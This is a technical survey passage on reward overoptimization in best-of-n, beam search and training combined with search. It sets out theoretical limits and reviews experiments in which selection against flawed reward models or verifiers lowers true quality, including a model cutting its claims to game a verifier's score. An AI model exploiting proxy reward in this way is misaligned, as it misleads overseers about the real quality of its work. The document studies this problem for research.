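Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models, whose scores looked mostly light-tailed. If errors are independent of true quality, light tails should prevent overoptimization, yet Gao and colleagues had observed it. Kwa and colleagues think this is probably because the errors do depend on true quality, although they allow that better methods might still find heavy tails.

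Some readers of *When is Goodhart catastrophic* had already objected to its assumption of independence. One pointed out that smiles usually indicate happy people, but not in a world full of smiling dummies. An optimizer that can produce the dummies will not make errors that look like random noise.

It is not enough to assume that errors are light-tailed and average zero at every level of quality. Kwa and colleagues give a counterexample in which true quality is normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Scores for outputs with quality between −1 and 1 include noise with a standard deviation of 2, and all other outputs are scored exactly. Here is the mean true quality of outputs scoring above various thresholds, compared with a version in which the noise has the same distribution for every output.

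| Minimum score | Noise on every output | Noise only on middling outputs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.49 | 0.74 |
| 3 | 0.81 | 0.34 |
| 10 | 2.1 | 0.57 |

Removing the noise from the best outputs makes selection worse at high thresholds. Errors no longer raise the scores of those outputs, so the highest scores go to middling outputs with large errors. Kwa and colleagues give 0 as the limit for the right-hand column, but the limit is 1, because middling outputs with quality close to 1 need the smallest errors to pass a high threshold. Their main point still holds, since mean quality stays bounded, whereas it grows without bound when every output is equally noisy.

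### How many candidates a noisy score can separate

*More Test-Time Compute Can Hurt* (Dalal, Hallak and colleagues, 2026) uses extreme-value theory, the statistics of maxima, to estimate when a search should stop adding candidates. Its model is one selection step of a beam search with n candidates. One candidate is correct and has a quality advantage of Δ over the other n − 1, which are equally bad. Each score includes independent normal noise with standard deviation σ.

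The correct candidate has one chance at a lucky score, and the wrong candidates have n − 1 chances between them. The expected score of the best wrong candidate therefore exceeds its true quality by about

σ√(2 ln(n − 1)).

This bias exceeds the correct candidate's advantage once n is larger than

1 + exp(Δ²/(2σ²)),

which Dalal and colleagues call the maximum useful candidate pool.

| Advantage Δ relative to noise σ | Maximum useful pool |
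|---|---|
| 1 | 2.6 |
| 2 | 8.4 |
| 3 | 91 |
| 4 | 2,982 |

Because the limit is exponential, a modest gain in the score's accuracy raises it a lot. Reducing the noise by a quarter, so that Δ/σ rises from 3 to 4, raises the limit by a factor of 33. In a beam search where each of k partial answers has k continuations, the pool contains k² candidates, so the maximum useful beam width is the square root of the largest useful pool size.

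Dalal and colleagues' model does not imply that search reduces performance beyond this limit, although they expect it to. With equal noise, the correct candidate is more likely to have the top score than any particular wrong one, so taking the top score beats choosing at random for every n. For example, if Δ equals σ and there are 100 candidates, nearly forty times the supposed maximum, the correct candidate has the top score about 8% of the time, while a random choice would find it 1% of the time.

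The limit also underestimates how many candidates can be searched before the top score becomes unreliable. At Δ = 3σ and 91 candidates, the top score still identifies the correct candidate about 69% of the time. This is partly because √(2 ln(n − 1)) overstates the bias for moderate n. For 90 wrong candidates, it gives 3.0σ, but the expected maximum of 90 normal draws is 2.5σ above their mean. The paper also gives a more accurate formula but derives the limit from the simpler one.

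The result also depends on the assumption that exactly one candidate is correct. Every additional candidate is then wrong, so the chance of selecting the correct one must fall. A real search draws more correct candidates as it widens. If a tenth of the base policy's outputs are correct and Δ equals σ, best-of-100 returns a correct output about half of the time. More draws would raise that share, because when correct and wrong outputs have the same normal noise, the proportion of correct outputs rises with the score. Dalal and colleagues acknowledge that their assumption is a worst case and that wider search may keep helping beyond the limit.

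The formula therefore shows when the top-scoring output from a large pool becomes unreliable. Search does worse than the base policy only if the score tends to favour worse outputs, as it would if scoring errors were larger for wrong answers than for correct ones. Dalal and colleagues found that wider search guided by a weak score lowered accuracy for two models, which equal noise alone cannot explain.

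*Mitigating Over-Optimization in PRM-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning by Optimizing the Guide* (Joo and Klabjan, 2026) extends the extreme-value analysis to a search that selects after every reasoning step. A partial answer is viable if some continuation of it reaches the correct result. The process reward model's score is the partial answer's true value plus a fixed bias and normal noise. Both the bias and the noise are largest in the early steps, when the final result is hardest to predict.

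They derive a lower bound on the chance that a search keeping only the top-scoring partial answer will choose one that cannot succeed. For any noise level λ, the search fails if every viable candidate's noise is below λ and at least one other candidate's noise exceeds λ plus the largest advantage of any viable candidate. With one viable candidate, 15 others and an advantage of σ, setting λ = 0.2σ gives a failure rate of at least 48%, while the actual rate is about 74%.

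No later step can fix such a failure, because the partial answer has no correct continuation. If the chance of keeping a viable answer is 26% at each step, the search still has one after five steps about once in 800 attempts. Choosing at random among the 16 candidates at each step would succeed about once in a million attempts. Joo and Klabjan note that a process reward model's errors are not all independent noise, because similar partial answers may share the same error.

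### When true reward has a single turning point

In the refund example, mean true reward has one peak, at 9 and 10 draws. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* proves more generally that, as n grows, mean true reward under best-of-n either moves in only one direction or reverses exactly once. The same holds for the exponentially tilted policy as its tilt becomes stronger. The paper distinguishes four cases by how true reward changes with proxy rank among the lowest- and highest-scoring outputs.

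| Case | True reward at the lowest ranks | True reward at the highest ranks | Mean true reward as optimization increases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monotonic improvement | Rises | Rises | Always rises |
| Reward hacking | Rises | Falls | Rises, then falls |
| "Reward grokking" | Falls | Rises | Falls, then rises |
| Immediate decline | Falls | Falls | Always falls |

The theorem is stated for any bounded true reward, which is too broad. Suppose an output has a true reward of 1 if its rank is between 0.4 and 0.6 or between 0.99 and 0.999, and 0 otherwise. Mean true reward under best-of-n is then 0.6^n − 0.4^n + 0.999^n − 0.99^n. This has three turning points, since it rises from 0.209 at one draw to 0.218 at two, falls to 0.085 at eight, climbs to 0.70 at about 255 and then falls towards zero.

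The conclusion does hold if true reward, plotted against proxy rank, has at most one peak or one valley. Increasing n moves probability steadily towards higher ranks, so the search policy's average true reward changes direction at most once. The refund example meets this condition, but real reward models may not, because different kinds of error can dominate at different scores. In the example with three turning points, an engineer who stopped testing at eight draws would miss the best setting.

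The table can also mislead at small n. The trend at the highest ranks determines what happens when n is large, but the effect of the second draw depends on more than the trend at the lowest ranks. Suppose that true reward rises from 0 to 1 over the lowest tenth of ranks and then falls steadily back to 0. The table would classify this as reward hacking with an initial improvement, but mean true reward drops from 0.50 with one draw to 0.37 with two, because most of the base policy's samples already rank above the peak.

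Finding the turning point requires measuring true reward, and the turning point can differ from prompt to prompt. Huang and colleagues warn that the safe number of draws for a given prompt may be impossible to know in practice.

### How fast the average error can grow

The cap on density ratios limits the damage without any assumption about the shape of the errors. Let ε be the root-mean-square difference between proxy and true reward on base outputs. The average size of the error under search is the base policy's average of (density ratio × error size). By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, this is at most

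√(base average of ratio² × base average of error²).

The average of the squared ratio under the base policy equals the average of the ratio under the search policy, which is at most n because no single ratio exceeds n. The average error under best-of-n is therefore at most √n × ε. Huang and colleagues use the same inequality with chi-squared divergence in place of n. With Mroueh's chi-squared bound for best-of-n, the factor √n becomes n/√(2n − 1), or roughly √(n/2). In the refund example, ε is 0.0995.

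| Draws n | Actual average error | Bound from chi-squared | Bound of √n × ε |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.010 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 10 | 0.095 | 0.23 | 0.31 |
| 100 | 0.63 | 0.71 | 0.99 |

The bound is loose for one draw but nearly exact for a hundred. The worst case for best-of-n is a large error on about one base output in n, because an error that rare can look harmless in a test but still turn up among the n outputs searched. Here the flaw affects one reply in a hundred.

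The bound holds for heavy-tailed errors as long as their mean square is finite. KL divergence gives no such guarantee, as the policy with a divergence of 0.02 nats showed. A comment on *When is Goodhart catastrophic* describes a 2025 theorem by Cassidy Laidlaw that also uses chi-squared divergence to bound the difference between proxy and true reward.

The same argument gives only a very weak bound for step-by-step search. For best-of-four at each of 20 steps, the density ratio is at most 4^20, so the bound on the average error is about a million times ε.

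### Regret and coverage

Fewer draws reduce the risk of selecting errors but make the search less likely to find a good answer. Huang and colleagues analyze this trade-off through regret, which is the mean true reward of a better policy minus that of the search policy. The better policy can be any that the designers would like to match.

The result depends on coverage, which is measured by a number C. C is the average, over answers drawn from the comparison policy, of that policy's probability for the answer divided by the base policy's probability for it. A larger C means worse coverage. If one in 16 of the base policy's answers is correct, and the comparison policy gives only those correct answers in their original proportions, every ratio is 16, so C is 16.

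With rewards between 0 and 1 and enough draws relative to C, they prove that the regret of best-of-n is at most of the order of

C × ln(1/ε)/n + √n × ε.

The first term reflects the chance of not drawing a good enough answer and shrinks as n grows, while the second is the bound on errors and grows with n. If C = 16 and ε = 0.01, and we ignore the logarithm and constant factors, the sum is 0.39 at 50 draws, 0.22 at 200 and 0.46 at 2,000. With the best n, regret is proportional to ε^(2/3), again apart from a logarithm.

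Huang and colleagues also prove that a tighter analysis could not substantially improve these rates. For any sufficiently large n, best-of-n has a regret of about √n × ε, up to logarithmic factors, on some problem with good coverage. Whatever n the designers choose, its regret is at least about ε^(2/3) on some problem.

When the score is wrong, some regret is unavoidable for any method that only samples from the base policy and looks up scores and probabilities. For C of at least 16, every such method has a regret of at least ¼ × √C × ε on some problem. With C = 16 and ε = 0.01, this lower bound is 0.01. The bound holds because good answers that make up 1/C of the base policy's outputs can all have an error of √C × ε without raising the root-mean-square error above ε. Good and bad answers can therefore get the same scores even when their true values differ by that much, and drawing more samples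 won't reveal the difference.

The gap between ε and ε^(2/3) matters more as reward models improve. Reducing the error by a factor of eight reduces the general limit by the same factor, but reduces the best guarantee for best-of-n by only a factor of four. Best-of-n's only setting, n, controls both how widely it searches and how strongly it selects for errors. Another selection rule in the same paper controls these separately and reaches the general limit up to a constant factor.

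Best-of-n does better if the comparison policy never gives any answer more than M times its base probability. The chance of missing a good answer then falls roughly as e^(−n/M), so n needs to exceed M only by a logarithmic factor. The regret becomes about √M × ε, again ignoring logarithms. In the example with one correct answer in 16, M and C are both 16, so well-tuned best-of-n is close to the best possible. It does worse relative to the best possible when the comparison policy has a moderate average ratio but makes a few answers far more likely than the base policy does.

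### A different verdict under win rate

Sriraman and Block argue that these results make best-of-n look worse than it is in practice. Designers often have no numerical true reward, only judgements about which of two answers is better. Sriraman and Block therefore measure performance by the true win rate against the base policy, and the reward model's error by how often it ranks two answers from the base policy in the wrong order. Doubling every reward model score would change the mean squared error but not this error rate.

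For a pairwise error rate of e, two terms bound how far best-of-n's win rate can fall below that of any chosen comparison policy. The first is about n × e, up to a logarithmic factor, and covers the risk of selecting errors. The second is the part of the comparison policy's probability that exceeds about n times the base probability, which best-of-n cannot reproduce. Every sampling method provably faces essentially the same trade-off on some problem, so best-of-n with a well-chosen n is optimal for win rate, up to a logarithmic factor.

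The two papers are consistent with each other. The hard cases for mean reward involve rare outputs with very large differences in true reward. These cases barely affect the win rate, because rare outputs appear in few comparisons and each loss counts the same however large the difference in reward.

Too many draws can still lower the win rate. In the refund example, the rate rises from 50% with one draw to 82% with ten, then falls to 37% with a hundred. Sriraman and Block agree that best-of-n is still vulnerable to reward hacking when n is large.

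The choice of objective matters most when some mistakes do much more harm than others. Suppose that each false promise in the refund example loses the shop 100 points instead of being merely worthless. Best-of-ten still has a win rate of 82%, because a false promise was already the worst kind of reply. But mean true reward falls from −0.51 with one draw to −8.7 with ten, so the shop does best with a single draw. Sriraman and Block show that a small pairwise error does not guarantee a good mean reward.

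## Experiments on language models: when more search lowers true quality

In theory, more search lowers true quality when bad answers get the highest scores. Experiments on language models test how often that happens and how much search it takes. They measure harm against different baselines, so a system can do worse than it did with less search, or worse than a majority vote, and still do much better than its base policy.

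### Best-of-n against a gold reward model

Gao and colleagues ran the experiment that later work follows. They used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters to stand in for true reward. It scored pairs of a GPT-3 model's answers to ordinary instructions, and the answer with the higher score always counted as better. The researchers used 90,000 of these comparisons to train proxy reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then optimized against each proxy and tracked the gold score, on a scale where the base policy averages 0.

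As optimization increased, the mean gold score rose and then fell. Let d be the square root of the KL divergence from the base policy. The curves that fitted best were

best-of-n: gold score = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: gold score = d(α − β ln d),

where α and β are constants that depend on the proxy and on the method. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 draws. They then ran 60,000 draws, about 10 nats, and the formula still held, so it had passed a real test of prediction. The reinforcement learning formula probably fails very close to the base policy, where it implies an infinitely steep rise.

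The best-of-n distances come from the standard KL formula, which gives only an upper bound, but the curve still describes how the gold score depends on n.

The best-of-n formula implies a slow decline. The gold score peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to the base policy's level at twice that distance, where the KL divergence is four times as large.

| Draws | KL formula | Share of the peak gain in gold score |
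|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.64 nats | 76% |
| 32 | 2.5 nats | 100% |
| 1,000 | 5.9 nats | 71% |
| 60,000 | 10.0 nats | about 0% |

Using 1,000 draws with this proxy would waste most of the computation and lose over a quarter of the available gain, but the answers would still be better than the base policy's. Under the reinforcement learning formula, the gold score returns to its starting level at about 7.4 times the KL divergence at which it peaks.

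These curves are averages over many prompts, and single prompts are much less regular. One prompt was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" With a 12-million-parameter proxy, the answer with the highest proxy score out of 10 was "A sponge", which had a proxy score of 0.23 and a gold score of 0.48. The best of 100 was a description of a tornado, with a proxy score of 0.90 but a gold score of −0.34. The best of 30,000 was a pothole, with a gold score of 0.55, the highest of all the answers listed.

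### Larger proxies, more data and larger policies

Larger proxies led to better gold scores. For best-of-n, both constants changed smoothly, roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the proxy's parameter count. For reinforcement learning, the same α fitted every proxy and only β changed. Gao and colleagues think β mostly reflects scoring errors on answers unlike the training data, so they interpret its lower value in larger proxies as greater robustness.

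The amount of training data also mattered. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size did little better than guessing, which gives a validation loss of 0.693. Repeating the same data did not help. Proxies averaged a loss of 0.686 after one pass over 2,000 comparisons and 0.684 after four, while 8,000 different comparisons gave 0.655.

Gao and colleagues compared policies with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters and saw no sign that the larger, more capable policy found more of the proxy's errors. The larger policy started with a higher gold score and gained less from optimization, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence, and the gap between proxy and gold scores was nearly the same. Two sizes are too few to establish a trend.

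Gao and colleagues reject KL divergence as a common scale for different methods because it grows with the logarithm of n under best-of-n, whereas it grows roughly with the square of the number of training steps under reinforcement learning without a KL penalty. At the same KL divergence, reinforcement learning has therefore gained less gold score than best-of-n, and its gold score also starts to decline later. The two methods look much more alike when gold score is plotted against proxy score, although reinforcement learning still starts with a larger gap between the two scores and reaches a higher peak.

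The design's main weakness is that the gold model and the proxies share an architecture, so they may share errors that people would notice. People could find the answers getting worse while the gold score is still rising, and this experiment would not detect it.

### Beam search on easy and hard questions

In *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally can be More Effective than Scaling Model Parameters*, Snell, Lee and colleagues (2024) compared best-of-n with beam search on 500 competition mathematics problems from the MATH benchmark. Their base policy was a version of Google's PaLM 2, and a process reward model estimated the chance that each partial solution would lead to a correct answer. Both methods ended with a weighted vote, which adds up the scores of all solutions that reach the same answer and returns the answer with the largest total.

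With small budgets, beam search clearly outperformed best-of-n. As the budget grew towards 256 solutions, its advantage shrank, and it often fell behind. Snell and colleagues divided the problems into five difficulty levels by how often the base policy solved them in 2,048 attempts. On the two easiest levels, beam search became less accurate as its budget grew, while best-of-n did not. On the next two levels, beam search consistently outperformed best-of-n. On the hardest level, no method made much progress. Each level has only about 100 problems, so small differences between methods are not strong evidence that one is better.

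Beam search returned some solutions that seem to exploit the score. Some of these ended in repetitive steps that added almost no information, and others had only one or two steps.

Lookahead search, with up to three extra steps per partial solution, performed worst for a given budget, although it should make the score more accurate. Snell and colleagues take its poor results as further evidence that stronger optimization exploits the reward model more. But they also counted the extra steps toward the budget, so a three-step lookahead with a budget of 256 could work on only 64 solutions at once. Having fewer solutions could explain the poor results without any exploitation.

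Choosing the better method for each level of difficulty gave nearly the same accuracy with 16 solutions per problem as best-of-n did with 64.

### The same search with two different scores

Dalal and colleagues held the search procedure fixed and changed the score. They ran beam search with widths from 1 to 4 on 5,975 questions in ten subjects, including mathematics, medicine and logic. Width 1 involves no selection, so it is the base policy.

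One score was perplexity, which requires no additional training and is low for text to which the model itself assigns a high probability. The other came from a process reward model trained on mathematics. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

| Base policy | Perplexity, width 1 | Perplexity, width 4 | Reward model, width 1 | Reward model, width 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 71.3 | 71.4 | 71.7 | 75.1 |
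| Llama-3.1-8B | 59.7 | 54.3 | 59.2 | 65.4 |
| Mistral-7B | 42.4 | 38.5 | 42.3 | 51.2 |

Searching by perplexity lowered Llama's score by 5.4 points and Mistral's by 3.9, while searching with the process reward model raised scores by 3.4 to 8.9 points. These estimates are quite uncertain. If we treat the results at widths 1 and 4 as independent, each loss is at most one and a half standard errors and each gain is about two. The difference between the two scoring methods is more convincing than any single figure, because all three models did better with the reward model.

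Dalal and colleagues examined Mistral's answers to biology questions, where perplexity search lowered accuracy from 63.0% to 59.7%. In 44% of 2,770 selections, the top two candidates differed by less than 0.1 in score, and in one case a wrong answer beat the correct one by 0.009. On 25 questions that the base policy answered correctly and the search answered incorrectly, the search's answers consistently had better scores. This is weak evidence of harm, because a search that selects for low perplexity will usually return text with lower perplexity than a single sample, whether or not its answer is correct.

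The experiment stops at width 4 because one subject at that width took about a week on one processor, so it does not show where the gains from the reward model would end. The paper's extreme-value formula predicts a limit for every score, but that limit depends on quantities that Dalal and colleagues did not measure.

*The Art of Scaling Test-Time Compute for Large Language Models* (Agarwal, Sengupta and Chakraborty, 2025) also found that high probability is a poor guide for search. The study tested eight open models on competition mathematics and graduate-level science questions, using a beam search that kept the most probable partial texts and had no reward model. The accuracy of DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, which were trained to reason at length, dropped sharply once the beam was wider than two. Accuracy fell more gradually for two models without such training. Even for the models least affected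 by wider beams, such as GPT-OSS-120B, accuracy stayed level or fell.

These searches used the base policy's own probability as the proxy, so they had no learned reward to exploit. Text can be more probable without being more correct. The result is therefore evidence against this score, but not against beam search with a good process reward model.

### Choosing among complete answers

The quality of the score matters just as much when search selects only once. Huang and colleagues generated 20,000 answers to each question and sampled from this pool to simulate best-of-n for many values of n. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, accuracy rose and then fell as n grew when the weakest of their four reward models chose the answers. The table gives the percentage change in accuracy from the base policy, Phi-3-Mini, when each reward model chose the best of 8,192 answers.

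| Reward model | Parameters | GSM8K | College and school exams (MMLU) | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OASST | 1.4 billion | −5.6 | −5.6 | +3.3 |
| GEMMA-RM | 2 billion | +4.1 | +7.6 | +15.4 |
| LLAMA-RM | 3 billion | +12.1 | +25.4 | +41.7 |
| ARMO-RM | 7 billion | +13.1 | +16.2 | +21.7 |

Only the loss on GSM8K is clearly larger than its margin of error, which is about 1.1. The margin for the exam questions is 5.5, so OASST may have made no difference there. With the two largest reward models, accuracy was still well above the base policy's at 8,192 draws, so a large n is not harmful in itself. The number of parameters is not a reliable sign of a good scorer either, since LLAMA-RM gained almost twice as much on MATH as the larger ARMO-RM.

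In *Fixing the Broken Compass*, Li, Cao and colleagues (2025) compared best-of-32 using a reward model with a majority vote among 32 answers, which needs no reward model. Best-of-32 was less accurate than the vote on easy mathematics problems but more accurate on hard ones. They found the same pattern with Monte Carlo tree search in place of best-of-n.

They describe this as reward models harming performance on easy questions, but the harm is relative to majority voting. On MATH, a single answer from Llama-3.1-8B was correct 38% of the time and a majority vote 57%. Best-of-n with a reward model that scored whole answers reached 47%, which is worse than voting but still better than a single answer. With a reward model that scored steps, it reached 62%.

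Li and colleagues also counted how often the chosen answer changed from correct to incorrect as they drew more samples. Such changes became more common as n grew, and reward models caused more of them than voting did. For most questions, the highest-scoring wrong answer appeared fewer than five times in the whole sample. They attribute this to reward models learning from pairs of typical answers and so misjudging unusual ones. This is plausible, but the count does not establish it, because if most wrong answers are rare, the highest-scoring one will usually be rare even when the reward model's errors are random.

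Their experiments with sampling temperature, a setting that controls how varied a model's output is, support the explanation better. Raising the temperature steadily lowered the accuracy of best-of-n. The accuracy of majority voting and the share of questions with at least one correct sample stayed about the same until the temperature passed 0.9. The samples still included correct answers, but the reward model gave them the top score less often.

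### Correct answers that selection misses

More samples nearly always make it more likely that at least one is correct. Researchers call this probability "coverage", distinct from the coverage of one policy by another in the theory of regret. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, analysed 10,000 published answers to each of 128 MATH problems. For Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a single answer was correct 27% of the time, majority-vote accuracy stayed near 43%, and coverage reached 98%, so voting captured less than a quarter of the possible improvement.

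Iyengar derives a simple formula for tests that accept or reject each answer. Let a be the probability that a sample is correct and accepted, and s the probability that it is accepted at all. If the program returns a random accepted answer, and returns nothing when the test rejects every sample, then its chance of success on a problem is

(a/s) × (1 − (1 − s)^N)

after N samples. Suppose that 30% of samples are correct, and that the test accepts 90% of correct samples and 10% of wrong ones. Then a is 0.27 and s is 0.34. Success rises from 27% with one sample to 78% with ten, and can never exceed 79%. Coverage, meanwhile, approaches 100%. Under this rule more samples never make the result worse, but they soon stop making it better.

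Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Apparent Search Gains to Selection Failures*, found a similar plateau in a planning task. Models had to combine 26 software tools into plans for responding to disasters, for example by mapping a flood and then assessing damage to buildings. The program returned the most common plan among about thirty samples. With Qwen3.5-9B, the first sample was correct on 107 of 183 tasks. From the fourth sample onwards, the program returned a correct plan on 124 to 129 tasks, although at least one sample was correct on 159 tasks at the full budget.

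In each of eleven sets of samples, the vote failed to select a correct plan that was among the samples on 18 to 34 tasks. Chen and colleagues checked 60 of these cases and found real planning errors in 57, such as the wrong tool or the wrong input to a later step. On one task, the same wrong plan received 25 of 32 votes. Drawing more samples cannot correct such an error, because the vote converges on the plan the base policy produces most often, and on these tasks that plan was wrong.

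A second model, which read the tools' specifications and chose among the three most common plans, did not solve the problem. The vote was wrong in 181 cases where one of those three plans was correct. The second model chose the correct plan in 90 of them, compared with 66 expected from guessing, but it also replaced 175 of the vote's correct choices with wrong ones. It had more opportunities to do harm because the vote had been right in 1,141 of the 1,647 cases in these samples.

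Chen and colleagues also tested whether tree search caused an apparent gain. With GPT-4o-mini, a procedure labelled as tree search found a correct plan on 153 tasks, against 139 for independent sampling. When they gave independent sampling the same prompt, it found one on 154. The procedure labelled as tree search had also been generating complete plans independently, so the gain came from the prompt. Comparisons between search methods can easily contain such differences in prompts.

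### An exploit that search did not find

A flawed score does harm only if the search finds answers that exploit the flaw. Lee, Kim and Park (2026), in *When Can You Trust an Agent's Own Verifier?*, built a test around a score whose flaw they knew in advance. A language model designed small machine-learning systems and justified its choices with claims, such as that some input was important. A program, the verifier, checked each claim by reversing the choice, retraining the system and measuring how much accuracy fell. The score was the average fall per claim. The model could raise this average by making only one or two safe claims, which would tell the reader very little.

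Lee and colleagues measured how strongly the verifier influenced the search by dividing the verifier's average contribution to the objective by the standard deviation of the accuracy scores. In their original system this pressure ratio was at most 0.089, so they could have concluded nothing from an absence of exploitation. They then raised the verifier's weight until the ratio reached 41.7 on one task and 63.7 on another, but the number of claims still did not fall. When they explained the scoring rule to the model and told it to state fewer claims, however, it cut the number by 18% to 35% on four of the six tasks.

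As Lee and colleagues acknowledge, this is weak evidence that the verifier is robust. Most runs had fewer than twenty rounds of proposals, and the feedback never included the number of claims. If the model seldom proposes a short list on its own, the search has few to select. At its highest setting, the extra weight did affect the final choice, which differed from the most accurate design in 72% of runs and had validation accuracy up to 0.19 lower.

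Exploitation became more visible when the model could query the checking program before finalizing its claims. On a credit-scoring task, the share of claims that passed rose from 40% to 50%, but the verifier's score on separate test data fell from 0.034 to 0.016. On a synthetic task, the model produced an average of 14.8 claims, down from 25.6. The scoring program treats very small systems differently, which may account for part of the drop on the test data.

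### What separates gain from loss

Iyengar proves that as n grows, the success rate of best-of-n on a problem approaches the share of correct answers among those with the very highest scores. A reward model's accuracy on typical answers therefore does not determine how well search works with it. With 4 to 64 samples, one score that combined many weak verifiers selected correct answers to 86% to 93% of MATH problems. On graduate-level science questions, the same score succeeded only 43% of the time, which was worse than having a single randomly chosen language model judge the answers.

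A reward model that is accurate for one base policy may also be inaccurate for another. Snell and colleagues first tried a process reward model trained on human judgements of GPT-4's solutions. Even best-of-n easily exploited this model when it scored PaLM 2's solutions, so they trained a new one on solutions from PaLM 2.

More capable models can also make a fixed test less reliable. Iyengar compared the standard tests for a set of programming problems with a much stricter set. The standard tests passed 1.5% of the wrong programs from Vicuna-7B, an early open model, and 31% of those from GPT-4o. For most of 19 reward models, wrong answers from a stronger model also passed a fixed threshold more often. The difference disappeared once Iyengar adjusted the threshold for each model, which suggests that the stronger model's answers, right and wrong, had all received higher scores. Tests that only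 pass or fail a program have no threshold to adjust in this way. Best-of-n compares answers from one model with each other, so a general rise in scores does not affect it, and these results need not conflict with the finding that larger policies did not overoptimize more.

Question difficulty matters partly because it limits how much accuracy search can add or remove. If the base policy answers a question correctly 90% of the time, search can add at most 10 percentage points but can remove up to 90. If the base policy is right 10% of the time, search can add up to 90 points and remove at most 10. The same reward model can therefore lower accuracy on easy questions and raise it on hard ones without being any better at judging the hard ones. On the hardest questions, search has almost no correct answers to select. Llama-3-8B-Instruct almost never solved 44 of the 128 MATH problems, which is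 why ten attempts produced a correct answer for only 61% of the 128. If every problem had been equally hard, ten attempts would have done so for 96%.

The strength of selection determines how much a given flaw matters. In the comparison by Snell and colleagues, best-of-256 could move at most 5.5 nats from the base policy. Beam search with the same budget and four continuations per step could move up to 18 nats on a ten-step solution, and only beam search lost accuracy on easy questions. But weak selection also has a drawback, because beam search gained more on harder questions.

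How strict selection should be also depends on how many candidates there are. Iyengar examined a programming agent in which a language model accepted or rejected each patch. With one attempt per problem, rejecting patches that scored below 0.5 lowered the share of solved problems from 32.5% to 25.1%, because this discarded correct patches with nothing to replace them. The planning method in the same paper used no filter for one attempt, a lenient filter for two, and a stricter one for four or more.

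## Search added to a policy already trained on the same reward

Developers often train a model on a reward and then search with the same reward. The shop, for example, can train its language model on its reward model's scores and then use the same reward model to pick the best of 16 replies. The trained model is the base policy for this search, so best-of-16 can make a reply at most 16 times as likely as it was after training. But training has already made high-scoring replies more common, and the two changes compound.

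### One search measured from two starting points

Write o(y) for the probability of a reply under the original model, b(y) for its probability after training, and s(y) for its probability when search is added. The density ratios multiply:

s(y)/o(y) = s(y)/b(y) × b(y)/o(y).

If training makes a policy ten times as likely to disclose an address, best-of-16 can make disclosure up to 160 times as likely as it was before training.

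KL divergences do not simply add, even though they are averages of the logarithms of these ratios. The divergence from the original model is

KL(s ‖ o) = KL(s ‖ b) + E[ln(b(y)/o(y))], averaged over the search policy's replies.

The cost of training, KL(b ‖ o), averages the same logarithm over the trained policy's replies. Search prefers the replies that training also favoured, so the average over its replies is larger. If training produces the exponentially tilted policy with strength β, the logarithm is βr minus a constant, and therefore

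KL(s ‖ o) = KL(s ‖ b) + KL(b ‖ o) + β × (rise in mean r due to search).

Suppose that proxy reward has a standard normal distribution under the original model and that training tilts this distribution with β = 2. The trained policy's scores then have a mean of 2 and the same spread as before, and its KL divergence from the original model is 2 nats. Best-of-16 sampling from the trained policy raises the mean by another 1.77.

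| Policy | Mean proxy reward | KL from the trained policy | KL from the original model | Replies scoring above 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original, one draft | 0 | 2.0 nats | 0 | 0.003% |
| Original, best of 16 | 1.77 | 0.30 nats | 1.84 nats | 0.05% |
| Trained, one draft | 2 | 0 | 2.0 nats | 2.3% |
| Trained, best of 16 | 3.77 | 1.84 nats | 7.4 nats | 31% |

Relative to the trained policy, search adds 1.84 nats of divergence, the maximum possible for best-of-16. Relative to the original model, it raises the divergence from 2 to 7.4 nats, an increase of 5.4. The last term of the formula, 2 × 1.77, accounts for the extra 3.5 nats.

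That term depends on how strongly the search score is correlated with the training reward. If the two were unrelated, the term would be zero and the total would be 3.8 nats. If their correlation were 0.5 among the trained policy's replies, the total would be 5.6 nats. Searching for the replies with the lowest training reward would reduce the total to 0.30 nats, because it would undo most of the training.

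The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) points out that the KL divergence of best-of-n can be measured from any other policy. The right reference policy depends on what the developer already knows. A developer who has used the trained model for months and wants to know what search will change should measure from that model. The original model is the better reference if the developer tested it for safety and wants to know whether the results still apply.

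A KL penalty usually keeps the policy close to the model as it was before reward training, as Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) explain in their survey *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. But the penalty acts only during training, so it does not limit the optimization that search adds afterward. In the example, a developer who stays within 2 nats during training ends up at 7.4 nats after switching on search.

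### When the second round of optimization adds little

An early experiment suggests that search may not work as well after training as it does before, contrary to the example's assumption. In *WebGPT*, Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021) trained versions of GPT-3 to look up questions on the web and write answers with references. They first trained the models to imitate people doing the task, then used the same reward model both as the reward for reinforcement learning and as the score for best-of-n.

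In experiments by Nakano and colleagues, people preferred the best of 64 answers from the imitation model to a single answer from it 68% of the time. They preferred a single answer from the model trained by reinforcement learning to one from the imitation model 58% of the time. Combining reinforcement learning with best-of-n gave little benefit over best-of-n alone. If the gains had been independent, the reinforcement-learned model should still have won about 58% of comparisons with the imitation model when both used best-of-n. The final systems did not use reinforcement learning.

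They suggest two reasons. Both methods optimize the same reward model, so they may run into the same errors. Reinforcement learning also makes a policy's outputs less varied, leaving search less to choose from. The experiment does not separate these explanations, but the normal example illustrates the second. If training had also halved the spread of the scores, best-of-16 would add 0.88 to the mean instead of 1.77. Its KL divergence from the trained policy would still be 1.84 nats.

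Two other factors may have favoured search in this comparison. The reward model was trained mostly on answers from imitation and best-of-n policies, so it may have been less reliable on answers from the model trained with reinforcement learning. With 64 attempts, the program could also visit many more websites and assess afterwards which visits had been useful.

### How many samples training is worth

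Another way to compare training with search is to count how many drafts from the original model it takes to match one draft from the trained model. In the normal example it takes about 27, since the best of 27 original drafts has a mean score of 2. Matching the best of 16 drafts from the trained model takes about 7,000 original drafts, far more than 27 × 16 = 432, because high scores are so rare under the original model that each further increase in score requires many more drafts.

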